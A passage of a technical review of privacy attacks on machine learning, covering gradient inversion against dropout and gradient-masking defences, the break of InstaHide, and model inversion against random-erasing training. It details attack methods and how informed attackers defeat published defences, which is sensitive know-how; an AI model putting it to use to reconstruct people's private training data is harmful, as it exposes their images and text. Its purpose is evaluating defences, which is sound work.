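| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

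The LeNet in the table is close to Zheng's design, with one dropout layer before the classifier, and dropout gives it almost no protection. For both LeNet and the ResNet, a larger convolutional network, the score hardly changes with the dropout rate. Scheliga and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single dropout layer, which leaves enough information for the attack in the gradients of the other layers.

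ViT-B/16 is a standard full-sized vision transformer. To reconstruct an image from it, the attacker had to find about 16.6 million mask values as well as 150,528 pixel values. This is possible because the gradient contains one number for each of the network's roughly 86 million weights. The attack scored higher with dropout than the ordinary attack did without it, so dropout did not protect these images.

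In transformers, the attack seems to succeed without finding most of the true masks. Scheliga and colleagues measured the distance between the recovered and the true masks, where 0 means they are identical. Two masks drawn independently at a rate of 0.25 differ in 37.5% of their entries on average, which would be a distance of about 0.375. For the fully connected network the distance was 0.02, so the attack had nearly found the masks. For the small transformer it was 0.25, but the image still scored 0.92. So even if an attack recovers the masks badly, a tester can't conclude that the image is safe.

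### Larger batches and more training steps

A participant usually computes a gradient on several images at once. This makes the attack harder, because each image adds its own masks and the gradient mixes the images together. The table gives the attack's SSIM on CIFAR-10 by batch size. Only the fourth row uses the term for the dropout rate.

| Network and dropout rate | 1 image | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
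|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fully connected, 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Vision transformer, 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, 0.25, using the known rate | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Vision transformer, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Knowing the dropout rate helped most with four and eight images, where it raised the score by 0.12. An attacker who doesn't know the rate can still run the attack without the extra term, starting from masks with entries around 0.5. In preliminary tests, the choice of starting masks made little difference.

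Scheliga and colleagues treat an SSIM below 0.6 as a critical threshold and argue that higher dropout rates reduce accuracy too much to be useful. This argument is strong for the fully connected network but weaker for the transformer. At a rate of 0.5, the transformer was 67.0% accurate, which is better than without dropout, and the attack scored only 0.22 with eight images. However, their scores for the ordinary attack without dropout are for single images, so it is unclear how much of the fall in score comes from dropout and how much from the larger batch.

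All these tests assume that the participant sends a gradient after one training step. In practice, participants often take several steps first and draw new masks at each. With ten steps on the same 16 images, an attacker would have to find about 78 million mask values for the small transformer. Scheliga and colleagues expected this to make the attack massively more complex and left it out of their threat model. Guo and colleagues found that gradient matching performs poorly after several local steps, which suggests that an attacker would struggle here even without dropout.

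### Language models

Dropout is also standard in language models. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, applied mask recovery to BERT and RoBERTa, which companies fine-tune to classify text. Their attack, GRAB, alternates between two searches. The first adjusts numerical representations of the words together with the dropout masks. The second orders the recovered words by trying them in each position and keeping the few best sentences so far. GRAB runs five rounds, each with 2,000 steps of the first search.

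They kept dropout on and froze the layer that turns words into numbers, because its gradient would otherwise reveal which words were present. The table shows how much the recovered words overlapped with the originals, from 0 to 100, ignoring word order. The texts were single sentences, typically of five to nine words.

| Model | Layers | Without learning the masks | Learning the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
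| BERT, small version | 6 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| BERT, base version | 12 | 76.9 | 87.7 |
| BERT, large version | 24 | 64.6 | 84.8 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 24 | 7.1 | 74.1 |

Learning the masks matters more in larger models, which Feng and colleagues attribute to their greater number of dropout layers. The two large models also needed different search settings. With the default settings, the attack that didn't learn the masks scored only 14.3 on large BERT. Better settings alone raised this by 50 points, and learning the masks added another 20. A tester who used only the default settings would have mistaken the effect of poor tuning for protection from dropout.

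Larger batches also weakened this attack, but less than the attack on the vision transformer. When the attacker knew neither the labels nor the exact sentence lengths, the score on base BERT fell from 80.7 with batches of two sentences to 53.8 with batches of 32. Feng and colleagues still recovered a significant portion of the text from batches of 128. Like Scheliga and colleagues, they assumed the participant sends a gradient after every batch.

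Raising the dropout rate is not a practical defence for BERT. Feng and colleagues measured the model's usefulness by the correlation between its answers and the correct ones, which is 0 if the model does no better than chance. As the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0. The attack got weaker but still recovered much of the text at a rate of 0.4.

### Combining dropout with other defences

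Feng and colleagues also tested dropout combined with gradient pruning. With 99% of the entries pruned, one version of their attack still scored 67.1, while two others scored below 1. The attacks all had the same gradient, so the low scores came from weaknesses in the attacks, not from missing information. The pruning reduced the model's correlation with the correct answers from 0.77 to 0.45.

They also added random noise to the gradients. The highest noise level they tried lowered the correlation to 0.25, but the formal privacy guarantee was still practically worthless. Its $\epsilon$ was more than 2 million, while useful guarantees usually have single-digit values. An attacker can often tell that a participant has added noise, because the noise changes the gradient's length, and can then rescale the gradient used for matching.

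Other random defences have a similar weakness. In *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022), Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland studied PRECODE, an extra module near the end of a network that replaces the network's internal signals with random samples. Because the samples changed at each step, an ordinary attack did not converge. The gradients of the module and the layers after it were nearly ten times as large as the rest, so their random changes dominated the attack's gradient matching. When the attacker matched only the gradients of the earlier layers, the attack worked again.

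This suggested combining the two defences, so that the module disrupts the later layers while the participant perturbs the gradients of some of the earlier ones, which the attacker now depends on. Scheliga and colleagues found that this prevented reconstruction in tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with less perturbation than would otherwise have been needed. The 2024 revision of the paper, *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion*, applies the idea behind the Dropout Inversion Attack more widely. The attacker imitates whatever randomness the participant used, and the defender responds by combining several random defences.

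### Trained image models

Scheliga and colleagues attacked untrained networks with random initial weights. Gradients usually shrink during training, so the results may not apply to trained networks.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested standard networks already trained on ImageNet. They accepted that an attacker can infer dropout masks for batches of fewer than four images, so they switched dropout off. They also gave the attacker the labels and used one image at a time. Even so, the attack on ViT-B/16 recovered little but noise, with an SSIM of 0.017. Scheliga and colleagues had scored 0.56 without dropout on a network also called ViT-B/16. Valadi and colleagues point out that the two set-ups differ and regard the results as complementary. The difference in training may explain part of the gap.

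If the attack fails without dropout, its failure with dropout is no evidence that dropout works. Testers therefore need to run the attack without dropout first, on the same trained network and with the same batch size.

The failure on ViT-B/16 doesn't prove that its gradients are safe either. Valadi and colleagues developed a check that takes little compute and moves in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, it tests whether any of ten random moves of the same length would improve the gradient match more than the move towards the image. On a version of ViT-B/16 adapted to CIFAR-10, a random move did better only 9% of the time. The gradient therefore contained a fairly clear signal along that path, but the full attack still couldn't reconstruct the image from noise. Their conclusions also don't cover attackers who have learned from other data what plausible images look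 like. One such attack, GradViT, has reconstructed 224×224-pixel images from the gradients of vision transformers.

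## Masks on shared gradients and on released data

A participant in federated learning can also compute its gradient normally and alter it just before sending it. This defence has to make gradient matching fail even for an attacker who knows how the participant altered the gradient.

### Which entries give the image away

Ordinary pruning leaves visible zeros, and the large entries it keeps may be the ones that matter most. *CENSOR* compares five attacks on ten ImageNet photographs, and four of the attacks scored higher against pruned gradients than against complete ones. For example, the SSIM for an attack that matches gradients by cosine similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.34. With only ten photographs, some of this could be chance, but pruning didn't help much.

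In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied which gradient entries a participant most needs to hide. Their encryption lets the server add up values from many participants without reading them. It doesn't harm the model, but encrypting a whole gradient can increase communication and computation by a factor of 10 to 100, so they looked for the smallest share of entries that would be enough to protect the data. Their attacker can see which entries are encrypted and ignores them when matching gradients.

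They ranked the entries in four ways and encrypted the top of each ranking. The table gives the smallest share of entries they had to encrypt to stop each attack. They counted an attack on images as stopped when the perceptual difference (LPIPS) between the reconstruction and the original was at least 0.3. For text, the word overlap had to be at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack and model | Largest gradient entries | Largest product of entry and weight | Entries most sensitive to the input | Largest weights |
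|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine matching, LeNet | 20% | 20% | 30% | Failed |
| Cosine matching, larger image network | 20% | 30% | 30% | Failed |
| LAMP, BERT | 40% | 60% | Failed | Failed |
| LAMP, GPT-2 (two data sets) | 10%, 10% | 50%, 30% | Failed, 60% | Failed |
| DAGER, GPT-2 (two data sets) | 1%, 1% | 4%, 2% | 0.5%, 0.2% | 0.2%, 0.2% |

LAMP reconstructs text by gradient matching with help from a language model, while DAGER uses the gradients of the attention layers to calculate which words were present. Encrypting 0.2% of the gradient entries, chosen by weight size, stopped DAGER, but choosing entries this way never stopped the other attacks. When encrypting so few entries stops an attack, it may therefore mean only that the attack is fragile. Choosing a part of the network by intuition also worked badly. LAMP still reached a word overlap of 0.71 when all of GPT-2's attention layers,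 which account for 23% of the gradient, were encrypted.

Hiding the largest gradient entries worked best overall, and a participant can find them without extra work. Ordinary pruning sends exactly these entries. Hiding a well-chosen 20% of a gradient can therefore protect an image better than hiding a much larger share.

The theory offered for this ranking is weaker than the experiments. Gu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the attacker's error by assuming that a reconstructed image produces random values in the encrypted entries. But if the visible entries are enough to identify the image, the reconstruction will produce the right values in the encrypted entries too, so they are assuming that the attack has failed. The experiments were small, with one image or sentence per gradient and only five or ten examples from each data set.

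### Soteria

In *Soteria*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed masking only one layer. Most image classifiers end in a fully connected layer that turns a list of features $r$ into a score for each class. This layer's gradient contains a scaled copy of $r$, just as the first-layer gradient in a fully connected network contains a scaled copy of the network's input.

Soteria replaces the features with a slightly different list $r'$ when it computes this layer's gradient. It looks for the change that would lead an attacker furthest from the private image $X$:

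$$\max_{r'} \|X - X'\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r - r'\|_0 \le \epsilon.$$

Here $X'$ is the image that the attacker would reconstruct from $r'$, and $\|r-r'\|_0$ counts the features that differ. Solving this exactly would be slow, so Soteria uses the slope of each feature. To bring feature $r_i$ down to zero, the image would have to move a distance of about

$$\frac{|r_i|}{\|\nabla_X r_i\|_2}.$$

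Soteria computes this distance for every feature and sets the features with the largest distances to zero. The matching columns of the layer's gradient then become zero too. The rest of the network still uses the true features, so all other gradients are unchanged.

The image and the weights determine the mask, so it involves no randomness. It also covers only a small share of the weights. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the last layer has 5,120 of about 11.2 million weights when there are ten classes, or 0.05%.

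### The best attack on a known defence

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues worked out in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* what an attacker should do with full knowledge of how a defence alters gradients. The attacker wins if the guess $x'$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of the private image. After receiving the gradient $g$, the attacker's chance of winning with that guess is the total probability of all images within that distance:

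$$P(\text{win} \mid x', g) = \int_{\|x-x'\| \le \rho} p(x \mid g)\, dx.$$

Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid g) = p(g \mid x)\,p(x)/p(g)$. The denominator is the same for every guess, so the attacker can ignore it. Taking the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound that is easier to maximise:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\|x-x'\| \le \rho}\big[\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)\big].$$

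In practice, the attacker samples a few images close to the current guess, averages the gradients of this objective and takes a step. The term $\log p(x)$ favours images that look realistic, and $\log p(g \mid x)$ contains everything the attacker knows about the defence.

Familiar attacks are special cases. If the defence adds normally distributed noise, $\log p(g \mid x)$ is the negative squared distance between the two gradients, up to constants, so maximising it means minimising that distance, as Zhu and colleagues' original attack did. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the attacker should minimise the sum of absolute differences instead.

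For a random mask, $p(g \mid x)$ is a sum over all possible masks, which sounds hopeless for a network with millions of weights. But if the defence keeps each entry independently with probability $q$ and then adds a little noise, the sum splits into one small calculation per entry:

$$\log p(g \mid x) = \sum_j \log\Big[q\,\phi_s\big(g_j - \hat g_j(x)\big) + (1-q)\,\phi_s(g_j)\Big].$$

Here $\hat g_j(x)$ is the value that image $x$ would produce without the defence, and $\phi_s$ is the normal density with standard deviation $s$. The first term covers the case where the defence kept the entry, and the second covers the case where the defence hid it.

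Suppose that $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, and that the correct image would produce a value of 1 where the attacker received 0. For this one entry, the squared-distance objective subtracts 50 from the correct image's score, while the objective above subtracts about 0.7 because it allows for the possibility that the mask hid the entry. An informed attacker can therefore account for all $2^m$ possible masks on $m$ entries without listing them.

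In tests with noise from a known distribution, the attack worked best when it used that distribution. Balunović and colleagues also attacked three published defences. Against Soteria, they dropped the defended layer from the comparison, because every other layer's gradient was intact. The second defence, automatic transformation search, distorts the training images in ways chosen to resist reconstruction. The third, PRECODE, is the module with random internal samples. It does not protect the image if the network's first layer is fully connected, because dividing a row of that layer's weight gradient by the matching bias gradient gives the image exactly, whatever happens in later layers. None of the three defences was effective against the stronger attacks early in training, though reconstruction became harder later.

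In *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout*, Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues later measured how much an attacker gains by ignoring the layer that Soteria masks. They used CI-Net, an attack that searches through the weights of an oversized image-generating network. On ImageNet photographs, its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.986 without a defence, 0.034 with Soteria, and 0.704 with Soteria when the attack ignored the masked layer. On chest X-rays the corresponding scores were 0.885, 0.021 and 0.338, so the attacker recovered much less of what Soteria had hidden there.

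Some attacks hardly needed the trick. *CENSOR* gives these SSIM scores for an untrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with one image per gradient:

| Attack | What it adjusts | No defence | Soteria | CENSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Pixels | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GI | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GGL | Input of an image generator | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GIAS | Input and weights of a generator | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
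| GIFD | Input and inner layers of a generator | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Soteria stopped both attacks on pixels, IG (the cosine-matching attack) and GI, but almost none of the others. A tester who ran only these two would have thought Soteria was as good as CENSOR.

### Replacing entries with noise

Gradient Dropout, which Sotthiwat and colleagues proposed in 2026, avoids both of Soteria's weaknesses because it covers every layer and leaves no zeros. It keeps each gradient entry with probability $p$, divides the kept entries by $p$, and replaces the rest with random numbers from a normal distribution. The scaling makes the altered gradient equal to the true one on average. With 60% to 80% of entries kept, a ResNet-18 reached about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% without the defence.

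Sotthiwat and colleagues ran two attacks that they describe as adaptive. One, Mjölnir, uses a diffusion model to clean the gradient before inverting it. The other is the trained network from *Learning To Invert*. Both recovered images from undefended gradients and rough shapes from gradients with ordinary added noise. When Gradient Dropout kept 60% of entries, Mjölnir recovered nothing recognisable, and the trained network produced only vague colours typical of the data set. The results are example pictures without scores. They also don't say whether they retrained the two attacks on gradients altered by Gradient Dropout, as an attacker who knew the defence would.

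They didn't test an attack built on the known distribution either. The formula for random masks needs only small changes. The attacker compares each received entry with $\hat g_j(x)/p$ and uses the replacement noise for the second case:

$$\log p(g \mid x) = \sum_j \log\Big[p\,\phi_\tau\big(g_j - \hat g_j(x)/p\big) + (1-p)\,\phi_\sigma(g_j)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the replacement noise and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The argument for the defence is that nobody can tell real entries from decoys by their values. But the attacker can also use a candidate image to predict the values. For the right image, about 60% of the predictions would be exactly right, and for a wrong one hardly any would. The difficulty is in the search, because a wrong image gets almost no hint about how to improve. An attacker could start with a large $\tau$ and reduce it gradually, but whether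 that works is an open question.

Their theorems don't rule this out. One gives a lower bound on the squared distance between the true and altered gradients. That prevents a perfect match, but an attack only needs the right image to match better than the others. The other shows that, in a large network, the cosine similarity between the two gradients almost never exceeds $\sqrt{p}$ by more than a small margin. With $p = 0.8$, $\sqrt{p}$ is about 0.89, so the gradients can still be very similar.

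### Sending a gradient at right angles

CENSOR sends a vector that is supposed to have nothing in common with the true gradient. For each layer, the participant draws a random vector and removes the part that points along the true gradient $g_l$:

$$d_l = v_l - \frac{v_l \cdot g_l}{g_l \cdot g_l}\, g_l, \qquad v_l \text{ random}.$$

It then rescales $d_l$ to the length of $g_l$. The participant makes 20 such vectors, tries a training step with each, and sends the one that lowers the loss most.

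The developers tested the defence against an attacker who knows this procedure. They combined GIFD with EOT. The attacker applied the defence to the candidate's gradient many times and averaged the results. The SSIM fell from 0.0094 to 0.0087 on ImageNet and stayed at 0.0195 on a set of faces. The developers took this as evidence that the defence is robust.

However, EOT could hardly have worked here. The random vectors point equally often in opposite directions, so without the final selection their average is zero for every candidate image. Averaging was the wrong attack because the participant sent one particular vector, and averaging over more vectors removes what little information the attacker had.

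A better attack would use the properties shared by every vector from CENSOR. When the attacker tests the right image, the received vector is at right angles to that image's gradient in every layer and has the same length, and a step along it lowers the loss. ResNet-18 has about 60 groups of weights, so the attacker gets roughly 120 exact conditions. These are far too few to determine 150,528 pixel values, but plenty to pick the right image from a list of candidates. CENSOR's developers warn that older defences may fail against an attacker with such a list.

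There is also a question about whether CENSOR always hides the gradient. For a small step $\eta$ along $d$, the loss changes to approximately

$$L(\theta - \eta d) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, d^\top H d,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. The middle term is zero because $d$ is at right angles to $g$, so the loss can fall only where it curves downwards. In the published pseudocode, the participant starts with the true gradient as its best choice and replaces it only if a random vector lowers the loss. If all 20 fail, it sends the true gradient unprotected.

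This could explain an odd result in *CENSOR*. Some reconstructions were recognisable when the participant tried one or five random vectors, but not when it tried 10 or 20, even though a single vector at right angles to the true gradient should hide the image as well as the best of 20. If each vector had, say, a 30% chance of lowering the loss, the participant would send the true gradient 70% of the time with one try, 17% with five, 3% with 10 and less than 0.1% with 20.

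*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, posted on 25 November 2026, proves that a step at right angles to the gradient can't lower a convex loss. It also reports that an error in CENSOR's defence function leaves the sent vector partly aligned with the true gradient, and that training may fail once the error is corrected. The paper doesn't identify the error and proposes a rival defence, so its claims about CENSOR need an independent check.

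That rival, called NODE, keeps the true gradient and adds noise at right angles to it. The noise is scaled so that the cosine similarity between the sent and true gradients always has the same value $\alpha$, for instance 0.2. The noise is then about five times as long as the gradient, or ten times for $\alpha = 0.1$. The main tests used five standard attacks, none of them designed for NODE. Here are the CIFAR-10 results for two of them, with the SSIM of the reconstructions:

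| Defence | Model accuracy | IG | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries, keeping the largest | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Dual gradient pruning (drops the largest and smallest) | 89.5% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient Dropout, keeping 30% | 87.8% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

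Both kinds of pruning look excellent against IG and nearly worthless against CI-Net. NODE does well against both, but an informed attacker would have more to work with. If $h$ is the gradient of a candidate image and $g'$ the one received, then in a network with $m$ weights

$$\cos(g', h) \approx \alpha \cos(g, h) \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With 11 million weights, the random part is about 0.0003. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the right image scores 0.2, and an image whose gradient is half aligned with the true gradient scores about 0.1. NODE shrinks all the scores but barely changes their order, so an attacker with a list of candidate images could still find the right one. Searching through all possible images is harder, because the search can find images that happen to fit the noise.

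NODE's developers also claim that it has the same formal privacy guarantee as a standard method that adds independent noise to every entry. Their proof equates the total length of NODE's noise with the standard method's noise per entry, but in this network the two differ by a factor of about 3,300.

NODE's tests also suggest that Gradient Dropout's noise may have been much larger than the real gradient entries in most layers. At a cosine of 0.7, NODE gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, where CI-Net scored 0.96. If Gradient Dropout's noise were about the same size as the real entries, keeping 80% of them would give a cosine of about 0.83, yet CI-Net scored only 0.02 against it on ImageNet. The different data sets could also explain the gap. Sotthiwat and colleagues compared the distributions of the noise and the real entries only in the first layer. If the noise is larger in other layers,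 an attacker could identify many of the noise entries by their size.

Another 2026 proposal, HyperFL++, withholds whole parts of the network (Guo, Huang and colleagues, *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*). Each participant keeps its final classifier and a private list of numbers, and shares only a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. Guo, Huang and colleagues ran IG for 10,000 steps on 50 images, and its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.64 against ordinary federated learning. They argue that an attack adapted to HyperFL++ would be practically impossible because it would have to find the missing parts along with the image, but they didn't try one. A large number of unknowns doesn't prove that a defence is safe, because the Dropout Inversion Attack succeeded with 16.6 million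 unknown mask values.

### InstaHide

Masks on released data face a similar problem, and the clearest example is InstaHide, which Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. It lets the owner of private photographs hand out encoded versions for others to train on. To make one encoding, the owner mixes two private images with several public ones, using random weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1. The owner then flips the sign of each pixel at random:

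$$c = \sigma \odot (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k).$$

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is a secret mask in which each entry is either $+1$ or $-1$. The owner mixes the labels with the same weights. The owner encodes each private image again on every pass through the data, and every encoding gets a new mask. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are $2^{3072}$ possible masks.

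Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021) broke the scheme in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They first took the absolute value of every pixel. If a pixel in the mixture is −0.3, the encoding contains either 0.3 or −0.3, and the absolute value is 0.3 in both cases. The attacker loses the sign of each pixel in the mixture but no longer needs to know the mask.

The attackers then had to find out which encodings contained the same private image, so they trained a neural network on encodings they had made themselves to judge whether two encodings shared an image. By comparing all the pairs, they sorted the encodings into groups with one private image in common, and each encoding belonged to two groups. They could largely work out the mixing weights from the mixed labels.

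This left a large set of equations. If encoding $i$ contains private image $x_j$ with weight $a_{ij}$, the attacker looks for the images that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big\| \,\Big|\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\Big| - |c_i|\, \Big\|^2,$$

and treats the public images as noise. Gradient descent was enough to solve this. Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of private images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also broke a public challenge by InstaHide's developers, who had released 5,000 encodings of 100 private images.

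### What repeated release gives an attacker

A single encoding from the challenge would have been very hard to undo because it mixes six unknown images. But the challenge encoded each private image about 100 times, each time mixing it with different private and public images and using different weights. For every pixel position, the attacker had 5,000 equations for 100 unknown values, and the public images largely averaged out.

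For example, suppose two private images have the values 0.6 and −0.2 at some pixel, and ignore the public images. An encoding with equal weights gives an absolute value of 0.2, which fits infinitely many pairs of values. A second encoding with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.36. Only four pairs fit both encodings, and two of them contain values outside the permitted range. The attacker is left with the right pair and the same pair with both signs reversed.

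Drawing a new mask each time didn't protect the images, because taking the absolute value removes any sign mask. Each new encoding gave the attacker another equation, so reusing one fixed encoding per image would have revealed less.

The same problem threatens defences that alter gradients, since a participant with little data keeps reusing the same images. Sotthiwat and colleagues see the changing of replaced positions at every step as a strength of Gradient Dropout. But if 60% of the entries are left unchanged each time, a given entry has only a 1% chance of staying hidden for five rounds in a row. If the weights stayed the same, the attacker could average the gradients. For an entry of 0.005 and noise of the same size, the typical error would fall from about 0.005 with one gradient to 0.001 with 25.

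In real training the weights change between rounds, so the gradients do too. The server knows each round's weights $W_t$, however, and can look for one image that explains all the gradients $g_t$ together:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \; \log p(x) + \sum_{t} \log p(g_t \mid x, W_t).$$

In the published tests of CENSOR and Gradient Dropout, the attacker uses one gradient at a time. *CENSOR* reports results for each of the first ten rounds, but the attacker starts over in every round.

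## Masks used only in training: random erasing against model inversion

Random erasing hides part of each photograph only during training, so the attacker has no mask to recover and no random draws to average over. Any protection must come from what the network did or didn't learn. Tran and colleagues call their version model inversion defence via random erasing (MIDRE). According to their project page, the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2025 with a featured certification. It includes an adaptive attack that used the masks and did worse than the ordinary attack.

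### How MIDRE works

Random erasing began as a way to help networks recognise partly hidden objects. Each time the network trains on an image, MIDRE picks an area between 10% of the image and a set maximum, places a square of that area at a random position within the image, and fills it with the average colour of ImageNet photographs. The rest of the training is unchanged.

The only setting is the maximum share of the image to erase. Tran and colleagues used 40% for 64×64-pixel images and tried 40% and 80% for 224×224 images. At the larger size, a square covering 10% of the image is 71 pixels wide, and one covering 80% is 200 pixels wide.

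Most of their high-resolution tests used the Plug & Play Attack (PPA) from *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022), which uses a ready-made face generator. PPA samples 2,000 random faces and keeps the 200 that the target model scores highest for the person under attack. It improves each by gradient descent, then keeps the 50 whose scores stay highest under 100 random crops. Attack accuracy is the share of these final faces that a separate classifier assigns to the right person.

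Tran and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. PPA's attack accuracy was 86.51% without a defence, 42.44% with erased squares covering up to 40% of the image, and 15.97% with squares covering up to 80%. The defended models also classified images slightly more accurately, at 97.90% and 95.47% respectively, compared with 95.43% for the undefended model.

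The improvement in accuracy may be partly due to a weak baseline. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, the main comparison uses an undefended model with 94.22% accuracy, the same figure as in *Plug & Play Attacks*. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 reached 97.69%, and erasing 20% or more of each image slightly lowered its accuracy.

### What the erased squares take away

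Tran and colleagues explain the protection in terms of features, the values in the network's second-to-last layer. The faces that model inversion finds tend to have features like those of the training images. A MIDRE model is trained on partly erased faces, so reconstructions from it have features like those of erased faces, which overlap only partly with the features of whole faces. The model can still recognise whole faces because their features remain far from those of other people's faces.

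Their evidence is a set of plots of these features. The reconstructions overlap with the private photographs when there is no defence, but with MIDRE they overlap with the erased photographs and only partly with the whole ones. The plots fit the explanation, but all the reconstructions came from PPA, and a poor reconstruction could lie away from the real faces whatever made the attack fail.

A second experiment compared three ways of hiding the same share of the training data from a ResNet-18. Random erasing moved the erased square every time, while fixed erasing kept it in one place for each photograph. The third method left out whole photographs, with a new selection in each pass through the data.

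| Share hidden | Model accuracy: random | Fixed | Whole images | Attack accuracy: random | Fixed | Whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.69% | 97.69% | 97.69% | 87.12% | 87.12% | 87.12% |
| 10% | 97.91% | 96.13% | 97.33% | 79.76% | 85.26% | 87.83% |
| 30% | 97.14% | 96.13% | 97.53% | 46.30% | 50.71% | 89.15% |
| 50% | 93.77% | 86.69% | 97.21% | 15.98% | 14.86% | 87.59% |

Covering half of every photograph gave a great deal of protection, but leaving out half the photographs in each pass gave none. The protection doesn't come mainly from changing the masks. Moving the square mainly improved the model's accuracy. It changed the attack's accuracy by at most a few points, and with half of each image covered, the fixed square protected slightly better. MaxViT, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern, with attack accuracy at that level of masking of 16.34% for moving squares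 and 16.11% for fixed ones.

Tran and colleagues think it matters that the model never sees a whole face, and so learns less about things like the distance between the eyes. Another possibility is that these models may lack information about the middle of the face in particular. A square that covers more than a quarter of the image has sides longer than half the image, so it covers the exact centre wherever it is placed. A square that covers 50% hides the central 17% at every training step. Tran and colleagues also tried hiding scattered pixels, or four or eight small patches, and got a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy. That would fit this explanation, because small patches often leave the centre visible. Erasing equally large areas around the edges would test it directly, but they don't report doing this.

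Showing the model fewer pixels isn't enough to prevent model inversion. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every FaceScrub photograph before training a ResNet-152. PPA still had an attack accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 63.4% against an undefended model whose training they stopped early to bring its own accuracy down to about the same level. As with random erasing, the model with deleted pixels was never trained on a complete face. But its training images may still have shown the rough layout of a face if the remaining pixels were spread across it, whereas erasing a large square removes a whole region.

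### The attack that used the masks

Tran and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the range of erased areas. At every attack step, this attacker covers part of the generated face with a random square before passing it to the target model. If $G$ is the generator, $T$ the target model and $m$ a random erasure, the ordinary attack on person $y$ minimises the first expression below and the adaptive attack minimises the second:

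$$L\big(T(G(z)),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_m\Big[L\big(T(m(G(z))),\, y\big)\Big].$$

They tried this on two models. The second was a VGG16 network trained on small photographs from CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces. The basic attack on this model was LOMMA combined with KedMI, which attacks the target model together with several networks trained to imitate it.

| Target model | Largest square | Attack accuracy, no defence | MIDRE, ordinary attack | MIDRE, attack with masks |
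|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 80% | 86.51% | 15.97% | 10.50% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 40% | 81.80% | 43.07% | 38.53% |

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum square size. The appendix on the adaptive attack gives the values in the table, but the main text swaps them where it discusses combining MIDRE with other defences. The appendix must be right, because the paper's list of settings gives 40% for all low-resolution models, and its full results give 15.97% for the ResNet-152 trained with squares of up to 80%.

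Tran and colleagues suggest that the attack did worse because the moving masks may have kept the reconstructed face from converging. They support this with loss curves, which fluctuated more with masks than without, even though PPA reduces its step size during the attack. They are much firmer in their conclusion that even fully informed attackers fail to reconstruct the faces accurately.

The curves are weak evidence about whether the attack converged. If they plot the loss that the attack was minimising, each point comes from a different mask. Covering the eyes at one step and the chin at the next would change the loss even if the reconstructed face stayed the same. Testing for convergence would require measuring how much the face changed between steps, or scoring it without a mask.

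### Why the attacker can leave the masks out

The finished MIDRE model uses no masks, so the attacker could have removed the randomness from the attack by deleting one line of code. This would have raised attack accuracy from 10.50% back to 15.97%. The lower score therefore reflects a poor use of the attacker's knowledge and does not change the lower bound on leakage set by the ordinary attack.

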